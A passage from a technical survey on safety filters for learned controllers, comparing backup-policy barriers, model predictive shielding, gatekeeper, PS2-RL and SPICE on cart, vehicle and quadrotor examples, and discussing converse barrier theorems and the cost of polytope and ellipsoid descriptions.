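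To use this function in a quadratic program, the filter must calculate how the current input affects each point of the predicted trajectory. Alongside the trajectory, it computes a sensitivity matrix, which contains the derivatives of the predicted state with respect to the starting state. This gives one barrier condition, linear in u, for each predicted time.

For the cart, applying u instead of full braking makes the predicted distance to the right wall at time t ahead shrink at rate t(1 + u). With α(h) = ch, the condition for that time is

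t(1 + u) ≤ c(1 − x − vt + t²/2).

The tightest of these conditions is at t = v, when the cart would stop. It simplifies to u ≤ −1 + ch/v, the same limit that the handwritten barrier gave.

This construction removes two of the difficulties with barrier functions. The backup policy's action always satisfies the conditions, so the program has a solution even when the actuators have limits. The engineer also doesn't need a higher-order barrier, because the cart's predicted position depends on its current acceleration.

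A computer can check only finitely many points of the trajectory, so the filter needs a margin to cover the points in between. Rabiee and Safari show that a sufficient margin is half the time between checks multiplied by the highest speed at which the state can move and by the steepest slope of the constraint function. For the cart, with speeds up to 2 and a check every 0.1 units of time, the margin is about 0.11.

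### Switching later, or planning the escape

Both methods can reject a learned action just because the backup policy would fail soon afterwards, even when the learned policy would have stayed safe. For example, if the cart is at x = 0 with v = 1.2 and the learned policy brakes fully, the cart stops at x = 0.72. If the half-strength backup took over after one step, the cart would not stop until x = 1.33, so a shield would reject the learned action.

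Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare both methods with a third, gatekeeper. Gatekeeper simulates running the task controller for some time and then switching to the backup policy, and looks for the latest switching time that works. In the cart example, full braking for half a unit of time followed by half-strength braking stops the cart at x = 0.965, so gatekeeper accepts the action. Kim and colleagues prove that wherever model predictive shielding leaves the task controller alone, gatekeeper does too, because gatekeeper also tries the shield's switching time.

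In the first simulation, a robot shares a corridor with an obstacle that fills the corridor's whole width and moves at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy moves the robot into a pocket in the side wall. In the second simulation, a car follows a clear lane, and the backup policy moves it to another lane. The table gives averages over five trials.

| Filter | Corridor: task controller in charge | Corridor: goal reached | Corridor: time per step | Highway: task controller in charge | Highway: time per step |
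|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms | 100% | 3.6 ms |
| gatekeeper, run in parallel | 87.5% | yes | 1.3 ms | 100% | 3.0 ms |

The other two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket. The scenarios suit gatekeeper, though, which Panagou, a co-author of the paper, helped develop. In the corridor, gatekeeper also has to predict much further ahead, covering up to 10 seconds under the task controller and 12 under the backup policy, and the forecast of the obstacle's motion has to be right for that whole time.

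Filters based on predictive control replace the fixed backup policy with an optimiser. Bastani describes a version that Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed in 2018, in which the filter checks whether a predictive controller can find a safe plan from the state the learned action would lead to. If it can, the machine takes the learned action, and otherwise it follows the plan from the current state. The optimiser would find full braking for the cart even if the engineer had thought only of half-strength braking. But it has to solve a constrained optimisation problem at every step, whereas a backup policy only has to be simulated. Bastani notes that the early versions focused on linear systems, for which this problem is tractable.

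### PS2-RL: learning the backup policy

Without an optimiser, the quality of the region depends on finding a good backup policy. Yun, Li and Azizan's PS2-RL method (*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, June 2026) trains a backup policy by reinforcement learning, then trains the task policy inside the resulting region.

**The base set** is a small ellipsoid around an equilibrium, with a stabilising linear controller, like the certified cores described earlier. For a vehicle in a lane, the equilibrium is driving along the centre at 5 m/s, and the ellipsoid reaches 0.21 m to either side. For a quadrotor, the equilibrium is hovering at 2 m.

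**The safe-arrival policy.** Outside the ellipsoid, a neural network steers the machine towards it. Its training objective is the value function

Q(s, u) = b(s) + β c(s) Q(s′, u′),

where s′ is the next state and u′ the network's action there. The indicator b is 1 in the base set and 0 elsewhere, and c is 1 while the machine is still outside the base set and within the constraints. The value is therefore βᴺ if the machine arrives safely after N steps, and 0 if it never arrives or breaks a constraint on the way. With β = 0.92, arriving in 5 steps is worth 0.66 and arriving in 10 is worth 0.43, so the network learns to arrive quickly. Fast arrival matters because the simulation has a fixed length, and a state counts as safe only if the machine gets back in time.

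The backup policy stays fixed after this training. At each control step, the computer simulates it and computes the backup barrier conditions along the rollout. For the vehicle, the simulation covers 1 second in 20 steps, which gives 21 points. Four constraints at each point, one condition for the base set and four actuator limits add up to 89 linear inequalities in two inputs.

**The projection layer.** The last layer of the task policy is a quadratic-program filter with these inequalities as its constraints. The layer is differentiable, so training can account for its corrections. As with other safety filters, the proof holds for any task network, provided the machine starts inside the region.

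### Experiments on a vehicle and a quadrotor

The vehicle is a unicycle model whose three state variables are lateral position, speed and heading. It must stay within 1.8 m of the lane's centre, but its reference path swings out to 2.5 m, so tracking the path closely conflicts with safety. The quadrotor has ten state variables and tracks a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 m, although it must stay below a ceiling at 3 m. For each method, Yun and colleagues trained policies with ten random seeds and ran 1,000 simulated episodes per seed.

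They first compared the learned backup policy with a hand-designed one. On a grid of vehicle states with speeds from 0 to 12 m/s, the hand-designed policy recovered from 23% of the states and the learned one from 33%. These percentages are of all states on the grid, including some from which no policy can recover. For example, the vehicle brakes at no more than 5 m/s², so no policy can bring it from 12 m/s to the base set within the 1-second limit.

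In a separate study, they trained a new backup policy with a 3-second limit and compared its region with a grid-based computation of the maximal control-invariant set. On the cross-section at 5 m/s, the speed of the base set's equilibrium, the region covered 98.18% of that set. A learned backup policy can therefore come close to the maximum at that speed, but the result doesn't measure coverage at other speeds or for the 1-second region in the driving tests.

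A full grid was not feasible for the quadrotor, so the evaluation used a sample of states relevant to the loop. The learned policy recovered from 84% of them and the hand-designed policy from 60%. Near the ceiling, the learned policy recovered from 69.3% and the hand-designed policy from 35.5%.

The next table shows how this affected performance on the task. The errors are root-mean-square distances from the reference, averaged over the middle half of the ten seeds.

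| Method | Vehicle: lateral error | Vehicle: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Explicit barrier function | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| High penalty, no filter | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
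| Lagrange multiplier, no filter | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |

A vehicle that followed the reference perfectly up to the lane's edge would have an error of 0.35 m, the lowest any safe policy can achieve. A vehicle that ignored the reference and drove straight down the centre would have an error of 1.77 m. PS2-RL is fairly close to the best possible result, while the policy with the explicit barrier, which came from a sum-of-squares program, hardly tracked the reference at all. So this particular barrier was very restrictive, but a better polynomial might have allowed much better tracking.

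The quadrotor's explicit barrier was also a weak baseline. It was a higher-order barrier whose condition involved only thrust, so the filter could not use the quadrotor's rotation to avoid the ceiling. Comparing the two versions of PS2-RL is more informative because they differ only in the backup policy. Learning that policy cut the vehicle's lateral error by 46% and the quadrotor's position error by 56%.

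The violations under model predictive shielding seem surprising because the method has a safety proof. Yun and colleagues suspect that rapid switching between the two policies caused them. The starting states may also have contributed, because the experimenters accepted them after checking that PS2-RL's backup policy could recover from them, but the shield used a different recovery policy.

They removed the projection layer from the best of the ten quadrotor policies to separate the layer's effect from that of training. Without the layer, the policy crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by an average of 0.49 m at the highest point. They also added the layer to the policy that this training run had started from, which had learned the loop without constraints. That version was always safe, but training with the layer reduced its tracking errors by a further 41 to 45%.

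On one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, training the backup policy took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor. Training the task policy took 4.3 hours for the vehicle and 12.7 hours for the quadrotor. Each decision took 0.34 ms for the vehicle, which has a control interval of 50 ms, and 0.62 ms for the quadrotor, which has an interval of 20 ms. Adding two side walls to the quadrotor's ceiling raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 and the decision time to 0.82 ms. All episodes were still safe, and the position error was 0.74 m.

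### What the simulation still depends on

PS2-RL avoids computing a large invariant set, but its guarantee depends entirely on a small one. The paper proves that a small enough ellipsoid exists for any smooth system that a linear controller can stabilise near an equilibrium inside the limits. Anyone using a particular ellipsoid still has to check that the nonlinear dynamics keep the state inside it. Yun and colleagues report that their ellipsoids respect the constraints and actuator limits, but they give no calculation for this check. Bastani's sum-of-squares program is one way to do it when the dynamics are polynomial.

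The model also has to be accurate for longer. A filter with an explicit region predicts one step, while PS2-RL predicts 1 or 2 seconds of motion, and small errors can build up over that time. The PS2-RL proof assumes known dynamics without disturbances, and in the experiments the filter's model matched the simulated machine. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

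*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses a predictive controller that learns both the dynamics and a barrier function, and discards simulated plans that break the barrier condition. Without a known model, the paper's theorem only bounds the probability of leaving the region within a fixed number of steps, and it requires the barrier condition to hold on the real system.

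The simulation must also finish on time. Bastani's shield can treat an unfinished simulation as a failure and apply the backup action, which is safe but interrupts the task. The decision times for PS2-RL were measured on a data-centre processor that a small drone could not carry.

Finally, the region has no formula that an engineer can inspect. An engineer can check whether a polytope contains every state in a certain range of heights and speeds by doing a short calculation for each face. Simulating the backup policy tests one starting state at a time, so even many successful runs leave the states between them unchecked. To cover the whole range, the engineer would have to bound all the trajectories that start in it, which is the kind of offline verification the method was meant to avoid.

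## Which safe trajectories each description leaves out

A safety filter rejects a safe trajectory if any part of it lies outside the filter's region. Suppose the cart starts at x = 0.4 with v = 1, coasts for 0.1 units of time and then brakes fully. It stops exactly at the wall, so the trajectory is safe. The best ellipse and the polygon with ten faces exclude even the first state. The polygon with 22 faces contains the first state but not (0.5, 1), where the braking starts, so its filter makes the cart brake at once. Of the cart's regions so far, only the exact leaf contains the whole trajectory.

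### The cart's figures side by side

The table collects the coverage figures for the cart, with the count of numbers that each description stores.

| Description | Numbers stored | Share of the safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon, 4 faces | 4 | 53% |
| Polygon, 6 faces | 6 | 71% |
| Polygon, 10 faces | 10 | 84% |
| Polygon, 22 faces | 22 | 93% |
| Best ellipse | 3 | 73% |
| Convex hull of three ellipses | 9 | 82% |
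| Barrier with a linear gain | 2 | 53% |
| Barrier from the braking distance | 2 | 100% |
| Backup policy, half braking | 3 | 71% |
| Backup policy, full braking for up to 2 units of time | 3 | 100% |

The polygons are symmetric, so we need to store only one face from each opposite pair. Scaling that face's offset to 1 leaves two numbers per pair. Storing the same polygons as zonotopes takes just as many numbers, two per generator. For the barriers, we store the position of the wall and either a gain or the braking strength. The backup policies also need a time limit.

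The braking-distance barrier covers every safe state with only two numbers because its formula, derived by solving the cart's equations by hand, already has the right shape. The count of numbers doesn't include the work of deriving it. The backup policy with full braking also covers every safe state without that derivation, but a computer has to simulate the braking at every step. Among the polygons and ellipses, the descriptions that use more numbers generally cover more safe states, although the best single ellipse covers a lot for a description with only three.

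For the cart with a speed limit of 1, the scores that Legat and Jungers give provide only a lower bound on coverage. The true safe region has area 11/3, and their test shape fills 80% of it, so a region that contains the test shape scaled by γ covers at least 0.80γ² of the safe states. The ellipse (γ = 0.81) therefore covers at least 52%, and the polynomial of degree 20 (γ = 0.98) covers at least 77%.

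### Most of a polygon's loss comes from invariance

Polygons with as many faces as those in the table could fit the leaf much more closely. If the corners lie on the leaf's curved edge at equal steps of velocity, a polygon with k sloping faces per side leaves out only 1/(4k²) of the area. However, such a polygon is generally not control-invariant in continuous time.

| Sloping faces per side | Corners on the curve | Control-invariant polygon |
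|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 53% |
| 2 | 94% | 71% |
| 4 | 98% | 84% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 93% |

The difference comes from the slopes of the faces. A face x + av ≤ c holds only if a is at least the highest velocity on the face, but a close fit would use the average velocity. Each face therefore excludes slightly too much, and these errors add up along the edge.

The loss also depends on when the cart's state has to be inside the polygon. Suppose the controller picks a new acceleration every 0.5 units of time and the state only has to be in the polygon at those moments. Full braking then takes the cart from the corner at speed 2 exactly to the corner at speed 1.5, then to the corners at 1, 0.5 and 0. By the vertex control theorem, the ten-sided polygon with its corners on the curve is then control-invariant, and it covers 98% of the leaf instead of 84%. Between decisions the state leaves the polygon,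 but it stays inside the leaf if the controller uses the corner inputs.

### The trade-off between size and complexity

*A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (2025) illustrates the trade-off with a simple one-dimensional example. A state x decays towards 0 at rate −x, and the safe interval runs from −2 to 1. The standard Lyapunov function x²/2 certifies only intervals centred on 0. The largest that fits runs from −1 to 1 and leaves out a third of the safe states. Using x² on the right and x²/4 on the left certifies the whole interval, but the description needs one more number.

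*Dynamic augmentation and complexity reduction of set-based constrained control*, a 2008 conference paper by Blanchini, Miani and Savorgnan, describes the general trade-off between a region's size and its complexity. A region of fixed complexity, such as an ellipsoid, may be much smaller than the maximal control-invariant set. Polytopes avoid this limit, but they make both the region and its controller more complicated.

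The controller can be the larger problem. One way to average the control inputs assigned to the polytope's corners is to cut the polytope into simplices and use a separate linear formula in each. For a system with four state variables and a polytope with 30 pairs of opposite corners, this takes 296 simplices. Blanchini and colleagues replace these formulas with a single linear controller that keeps the same region but must store 26 internal variables.

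Blanchini and colleagues also simplify the region itself. Their example resembles the cart, except that the speed fades by 2% per step, and the position, speed and input all have a limit of 1. The maximal set has 28 corners. The algorithm repeatedly drops a corner that lies close to another until eight remain. It then shrinks the polygon until every corner has a safe input, and pushes the corners back out one at a time as far as possible while keeping the polygon invariant. The result is smaller than the maximal set, but they only plot it and don't report areas.

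### What two state variables cannot show

All of these losses are milder for the cart than for systems with more state variables. Suppose a region has the same shape as the true safe region but would have to be 10% larger in every direction to match it. It covers 83% of the safe states when there are two state variables, but only 32% when there are twelve, as in a quadrotor model.

Ellipsoids can leave out more of the safe region in higher dimensions than they do in the cart example. The largest ellipse inside a square covers 79% of it, while the largest ellipsoid inside a 12-dimensional cube covers only 0.03%, because nearly all of the cube's volume is near its corners. Volume can exaggerate the loss, since a quadrotor rarely needs to be at the limit of all twelve variables at once. This is one reason to measure coverage on states relevant to the task, as in the PS2-RL quadrotor experiments.

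A polytope can follow the corners of a cube but needs many faces to fit a rounded region. *Hardness of approximation of centered convex bodies by polytopes* (Huang and Rudelson, 2026) measures the fit by the factor λ by which the polytope has to grow to contain the region. For a centrally symmetric region in n dimensions, a polytope with N corners can achieve a λ of √(n/log N), up to logarithmic factors. To keep λ fixed as n grows, N has to grow exponentially in n.

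Regions without that symmetry can require a larger λ. Huang and Rudelson prove that for some of them λ must be at least a constant times n/log N, even when the centre of mass is at the origin. The same bound holds if N counts faces instead of corners. Safe regions are often asymmetric, as when a drone has a floor close below it and open air above.

### A shape that zonotopes cannot approach

In the plane, zonotopes can approximate every centrally symmetric convex region, so the cart example is no reason to avoid them. *Ising systems, measures on the sphere, and zonoids* (2023) notes that in three dimensions, the regions zonotopes can approximate are nowhere dense among the symmetric convex ones, so an arbitrarily small change to any symmetric convex region can produce one that zonotopes cannot approximate.

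Limiting the sum of three absolute deviations, |x| + |y| + |z| ≤ 1, gives an octahedral region. The octahedron's factor of 3/2, which Houska and colleagues cite, comes from the mathematician Rolf Schneider.

A short calculation shows where the factor comes from. A line segment from −g to g reaches |z·g| in direction z, and the reach of a zonotope centred at the origin is the sum over its segments. Any three numbers satisfy

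|g₁ + g₂ + g₃| + |−g₁ + g₂ + g₃| + |g₁ − g₂ + g₃| + |g₁ + g₂ − g₃| ≥ 2(|g₁| + |g₂| + |g₃|).

Adding this up over the segments shows that the sum of a zonotope's reaches in the four diagonal directions, such as (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), is at least twice the sum of its reaches along the three axes. The octahedron has reach 1 in all seven directions, so its diagonal sum is 4, which is less than twice its axis sum of 3, and it is not a zonotope. A zonotope that contains the octahedron reaches at least 1 along each axis, so its diagonal reaches sum to at least 6 and one of them is at least 3/2.

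Averaging over signs shows that, for a zonotope inside an octahedral safe region, some safe states are 1.5 times as far from the centre as the zonotope reaches in their direction. In twelve dimensions, the same argument gives a factor of at least 2.7.

### Obstacles and unions of polyhedra

An obstacle makes the set of allowed states non-convex, so a single polytope or ellipsoid leaves out entire safe routes. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) instead describes the allowed states as a union of polyhedra. At each step, its method, SPICE, checks whether some sequence of actions keeps the machine in those states for the next H steps. It does not compute a control-invariant set.

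SPICE also learns its model of the machine. The first batch of training runs is unprotected because there is no model yet. After that, SPICE repeatedly collects data with the filter on, refits the model and trains the policy in simulation.

The filter uses the weakest precondition, an idea Edsger Dijkstra introduced for reasoning about programs. A weakest precondition is the loosest condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. If a program adds 1 to x and the output must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. In SPICE, the program is the model of the machine.

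The calculation has three stages. The filter first approximates the model near the current state and the proposed action by a linear one,

next state = As + Bu + c + Δ,

where each entry of the unknown error Δ is between −ε and ε.

The filter then works backwards from the last step, H. If the allowed states satisfy Ps + q ≤ 0, it takes this constraint at step H and replaces the state with its linear formula in terms of the state and action at step H − 1. It sets each entry of Δ to ε or −ε, whichever makes the constraint harder to satisfy. The result is still linear, so the filter can repeat the substitution until only the known current state and the future actions u₀, …, u_{H−1} remain.

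Finally, the filter solves a quadratic program to find a sequence of actions that satisfies these constraints, with u₀ as close as possible to the policy's proposal. The machine applies u₀, and the filter starts again at the next step.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must keep its speed at or below 1. Its speed changes by 0.1a per step plus an error of at most 0.01, where a is the acceleration. The car is at speed 0.9 and the filter looks two steps ahead. Substituting backwards with the worst errors gives

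- 0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1, or a₀ ≤ 0.9
- 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1, or a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8

If the policy proposes a₀ = 1, the paper's answer is 0.8. This is correct for a car that cannot brake, because its a₁ is at least 0. A car with brakes can use a₀ = 0.9 and then a₁ = −0.1, so the filter would allow 0.9.

### One polyhedron for the whole plan

With a union of N polyhedra, the machine can be in any of them at each step, so there are Nᴴ combinations over H steps. Each combination would need its own quadratic program. For ten polyhedra and five steps, that would be 100,000 programs.

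SPICE reduces the number of cases to N by requiring the machine to stay in the same polyhedron for all H steps. This is stricter than requiring the state to be in some polyhedron at each step, so the simplification never admits a sequence that breaks the constraints in the model. But it rejects sequences that change polyhedron during those steps.

Anderson and colleagues use a robot in the plane as their example. The allowed region is x ≥ 2 or y ≤ 1, which is everything except the upper left. The robot controls its accelerations aˣ and aʸ, and each step lasts 0.1 units of time. For H = 2 and starting velocities vˣ and vʸ, an action passes the check if at least one of these pairs holds:

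- x + 0.1vˣ ≥ 2 and x + 0.2vˣ + 0.01aˣ ≥ 2
- y + 0.1vʸ ≤ 1 and y + 0.2vʸ + 0.01aʸ ≤ 1

Suppose the robot is at (1.85, 0.92), moves right at speed 1 and up at speed 0.5, and can accelerate by at most 1 in each direction. If it goes straight on, it passes through (1.95, 0.97) and (2.05, 1.02). This path is safe throughout because it crosses x = 2 at a height of 0.995, just below the forbidden corner. But SPICE finds no safe action. The first pair of constraints fails because 1.95 is less than 2, and the second would require aʸ ≤ −2, which is beyond the robot's acceleration limit.

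SPICE would also let the robot get into this position, because one step earlier, at (1.75, 0.87), going straight on satisfies the second pair. When the program has no solution, SPICE switches to a simple backup controller, which cannot always keep the robot safe.

A third polyhedron solves the problem for this trajectory. The half-plane y − 1 ≤ 0.5(x − 2) touches the forbidden corner, lies entirely in the allowed region and contains the robot's next two positions. Adding it means solving a third quadratic program at every step. A robot that turns the corner more steeply would need another half-plane, so for non-convex regions, too, covering more safe trajectories requires a more complex description.

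In their Appendix B, Anderson and colleagues argue that the restriction is mild if the polyhedra overlap, meaning that their intersection has positive volume. In the example, the overlap is the lower right, where x ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1. A robot that goes far enough into it before turning up can satisfy the second pair until the first one holds. The appendix then considers pairs of polyhedra that do not overlap:

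- If they are disconnected, no safe trajectory leads from one to the other, so SPICE loses nothing.
- If they share part of a face, the engineer can add a polyhedron that overlaps both. It is the convex hull of the shared part, one point inside the first polyhedron and one inside the second.
- If they meet only in something smaller, such as a corner, every crossing passes arbitrarily close to unsafe states, and any disturbance could cause a violation.

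In the second construction, the line between the two chosen points must cross the shared part, a condition the appendix omits. Otherwise, the new polyhedron can extend into the unsafe states. The overlap condition also doesn't account for speed, and a fast robot may be unable to stay in one polyhedron until all of its next H positions lie in the other.

SPICE can also accept unsafe trajectories, because it checks only H steps ahead. With five steps of 0.1, it would accept full braking for the cart at x = 0 and v = 1.5, even though no action can keep that cart safe. SPICE therefore excludes some safe trajectories and still doesn't guarantee safety beyond H steps.

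### What SPICE achieved in experiments

Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with two other methods on ten simulated tasks, with nine random seeds each and a horizon of five steps. The first, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), uses no model. The second is their own version of the conservative safety critic, in which a neural network estimates whether an action will eventually lead to a violation. It uses the same learning code as SPICE and differs only in the filter. The table gives the number of violations during training on eight of the tasks. No method had any violations on the other two.

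| Task | CPO | Safety critic | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle 2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Road, 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 |

The paper reports that SPICE reduces violations by an average of 89% compared with CPO and 73% compared with the safety critic, using the geometric mean of the ratios. Two tasks, mountain car and obstacle, account for most of this reduction. Without them, the safety critic has only about 9% more violations than SPICE by the same measure, and on three tasks it has fewer. CPO still has 2.8 times as many as SPICE. In most tasks SPICE earned nearly as much reward as CPO, so the trajectories it ruled out did not seem to matter much.

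A longer horizon helped on the obstacle task, but very long horizons increased the number of violations on several others, including cruise control and mountain car. The error ε enters once per predicted step, so the margins grow until the program rejects every action and the backup controller takes over. According to Anderson and colleagues, the method's most important limitation is that the linear model is accurate only in a small area.

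*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves on parts of this design. Its shield also learns its model during training, and in most test environments it allowed about as many violations as a shield that knew the true model. But the method applies to Markov decision processes, in which the model is a table of transition probabilities between states, so the result does not carry over directly to continuous control.

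*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) explains why that step is difficult. Methods that solve such finite models can cover an unlimited time horizon, but they have to divide a continuous state space into cells, which often significantly reduces precision and safety. The paper attributes such trade-offs to trying to compute shields fully automatically.

### Does every safe region have a barrier function?

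A barrier function can have any shape, so it might never have to leave out a safe state. Converse theorems concern whether a barrier function exists for a given region in which some controller can keep the machine.

If some controller can keep the state inside a bounded region, the region usually has a barrier function. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) begins with a known theorem about a closed, bounded region where a smooth function h is non-negative. If the gradient of h is not zero anywhere on the boundary, and some controller keeps the state inside without its output changing too abruptly with the state, then h itself is a barrier function. By Nagumo's theorem, h cannot decrease on the boundary under this controller. Among the states where h is between 0 and r, its rate of decrease has a finite maximum because the region is bounded.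 The engineer only has to choose an α(r) that permits this rate.

The cart's leaf-shaped region does not quite meet these conditions, because no smooth function with a non-zero gradient on the boundary can produce its two sharp tips. Using one braking-distance function per wall avoids the problem. Rounding off the tips does too, but it removes a small part of the region.

In an unbounded region, an obvious choice of h may not be a barrier function. Mestres and Cortés give an example with two state variables, where x changes at rate xy + 1, y changes at rate −y + u, and the safe region is x ≥ 0. On the boundary x always grows at rate 1, so the region is safe whatever the controller does. But h = x is not a barrier function, because at x = 1 it falls at rate −y − 1, which exceeds any fixed limit α(1) when y is negative enough. The function eʸx describes the same region and is a barrier function,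 since with u = 0 it grows at rate eʸ.

A barrier function provably exists under any of several conditions. One is that some safe controller keeps every trajectory that starts inside the region at least a fixed distance, measured by h, from the boundary. Another is that the system, h and a safe controller are all polynomial. If the decay term may take a more general form, a barrier function exists for every safe region. *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends this more general form for unbounded regions.

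*On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Sanfelice, 2022) describes a safe system that has no continuous barrier function of the state. The state moves in the plane, and the safe region is the origin alone, where the state stays put. Infinitely many circular orbits surround the origin, with radii approaching zero, and between neighbouring orbits the state spirals from the inner one to the outer one.

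A barrier function B, with its sign reversed so that it must not increase along a trajectory, would be zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. Because the state spirals outwards, B must be at least as large on each orbit as on the next one out. B therefore cannot approach zero near the origin, although continuity requires it to. Maghenem and Sanfelice show that a barrier that also depends on time exists whenever the system's solutions never end in finite time and the dynamics satisfy mild conditions.

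The example matters little in practice, because the slightest disturbance pushes the state out of a safe region that consists of a single point. Ratschan (2017) proves in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* that every system described by an ordinary differential equation does have a barrier certificate if it stays safe under small disturbances. Liu (2020) constructs one from a Lyapunov function in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*.

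These theorems assume that the region is already known to be safe, so they do not help to find it. They also concern only safety. Mestres and Cortés point out that if the unsafe states include an isolated obstacle, such as a pillar, no single function of a common type can certify both that the robot avoids the obstacle and that it reaches its goal from every safe state.

### When the degree of the polynomial is fixed

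Even if a barrier function exists, it may not belong to the family of functions that a computer searches. Sum-of-squares programs search over polynomials up to a chosen degree. In one variable, a polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, so it cannot separate safe states from unsafe ones if they alternate more than d times.

*Closure Certificates* (2023) proves that for every degree d there is a safe system that no polynomial barrier of degree d can certify. The example has d + 3 isolated unsafe states, at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A linear function is enough if it may depend on two states instead of one, but searching for such functions takes more computation.

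For the cart, no polynomial of any degree describes the leaf exactly. Part of the leaf's edge lies on the parabola x + v²/2 = 1. A polynomial that is zero along part of this parabola is zero along all of it, and if it changes sign across that part, it changes sign across the rest. The lower half of the parabola runs through the inside of the leaf, for example through (0.5, −1), so the polynomial would be negative at some safe states. The braking-distance function avoids this by using a different formula for v < 0.

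Raising the degree of a polynomial barrier certificate can greatly improve the bound it gives. *$k$-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives an example with one state variable, which halves at each step and receives a little noise. A polynomial of degree 3 proves that the system stays safe with probability at least 0.6%. Degree 6 raises this bound to 10.8% and degree 10 to 38.9%. The system is the same in all three cases, so the low figures are due to the certificate rather than a high risk of the system becoming unsafe. The paper obtains tighter bounds by combining several simpler polynomials.

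The search can also reject a region that the polynomial describes exactly. Legat and Jungers show this for an older method of finding polynomial regions. In their example, a single variable decays according to ẋ = −x, so a state that starts in the region x⁴ ≤ 1 stays there. But to make the problem convex, the method treats x² and x as unrelated quantities, and its condition then fails. They conclude that for linear systems the method is essentially useful only for ellipsoids.

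*One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow* (2026) proves a converse theorem with a polynomial certificate that is valid both in continuous time and for step-by-step approximations. The theorem gives no upper bound on the certificate's degree or the size of its coefficients. The paper also shows that, for a fixed degree and number of state variables, an algorithm can decide whether such a certificate exists in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. If none exists, the system may be unsafe, or it may only need a certificate of higher degree.

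## What it costs to check a region as the number of states grows

The cart has only two state variables, so almost any method can check its regions quickly. A quadrotor model has ten or twelve, and a convoy of ten vehicles has at least twenty. The table shows how five quantities that affect how much computation a proof needs grow with the number of states. Monomials are products of powers of the state variables, such as x²v, and a polynomial barrier is a weighted sum of them.

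| Quantity | 2 states | 10 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of a cube | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| Corners of a cube | 4 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Numbers that describe an ellipsoid | 3 | 55 | 210 |
| Monomials up to degree 3 | 10 | 286 | 1,771 |
| Grid points, 100 per state variable | 10,000 | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |

The numbers of corners and grid points grow exponentially with the number of states, while the other three grow only as a power of it. A description therefore takes much less computation to check if its proof doesn't require checking every corner or grid point.

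### Faces, corners and sums of polytopes

A cube in n dimensions has 2n faces and 2ⁿ corners. With 20 states, a safety filter given the faces evaluates 40 inequalities per step, but the vertex control theorem requires a safe input at each of about a million corners. Houska and colleagues also count the edges and all other faces of intermediate dimension, which brings the total to 3ⁿ, or 3.5 billion for 20 states.

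Storing the corners instead of the faces helps only for some shapes. The region |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1 has 2n corners but 2ⁿ faces, and other polytopes can have even more faces for the same number of corners. By a theorem of McMullen, a polytope with v corners can have on the order of v^(n/2) faces, so one with 40 corners in 20 dimensions can have 40 million. A simplex has only n + 1 corners and n + 1 faces, so 21 inputs would certify one in 20 dimensions, but few safe regions look like a simplex.

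It is also hard to compute the set of states from which the machine can reach a polytope Ω in one step. A state s belongs to this set if As + Bu is in Ω for some admissible input u, which means that As is the sum of a point in Ω and a point of the form −Bu. All such sums form a Minkowski sum, and listing its faces is NP-hard. Eliminating the input by projection is just as hard.

Fiacchini and Alamir (2018) timed polytope projections with a standard toolbox in *Computing control invariant sets in high dimension is easy*. Projecting a random polytope from 10 dimensions onto 5 took more than 40 seconds, and from 12 onto 6 more than 15 minutes. When they computed the Minkowski sums explicitly, they could not handle more than four states.

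### A linear program instead of a projection

They reply that a proof of invariance doesn't need the faces of these sums. They certify the same convex hull as in their earlier paper, built from the states that can reach a simple polytope Ω, such as a box. This hull is control-invariant if N steps of admissible inputs can bring the machine from every state in Ω back to Ω within the constraints.

The starting states and input sequences that succeed form a polyhedron whose faces follow directly from A, B and the limits. Only its projection onto the states is hard to compute. Fiacchini and Alamir avoid the projection by looking, in effect, for inputs that depend linearly on the starting state, uᵢ = Kᵢs. Substituting these formulas removes the inputs and leaves inequalities Gs ≤ g in the state alone. If Ω is the set Hs ≤ h, it satisfies them exactly when there is a matrix T with no negative entries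 such that

TH = G and Th ≤ g.

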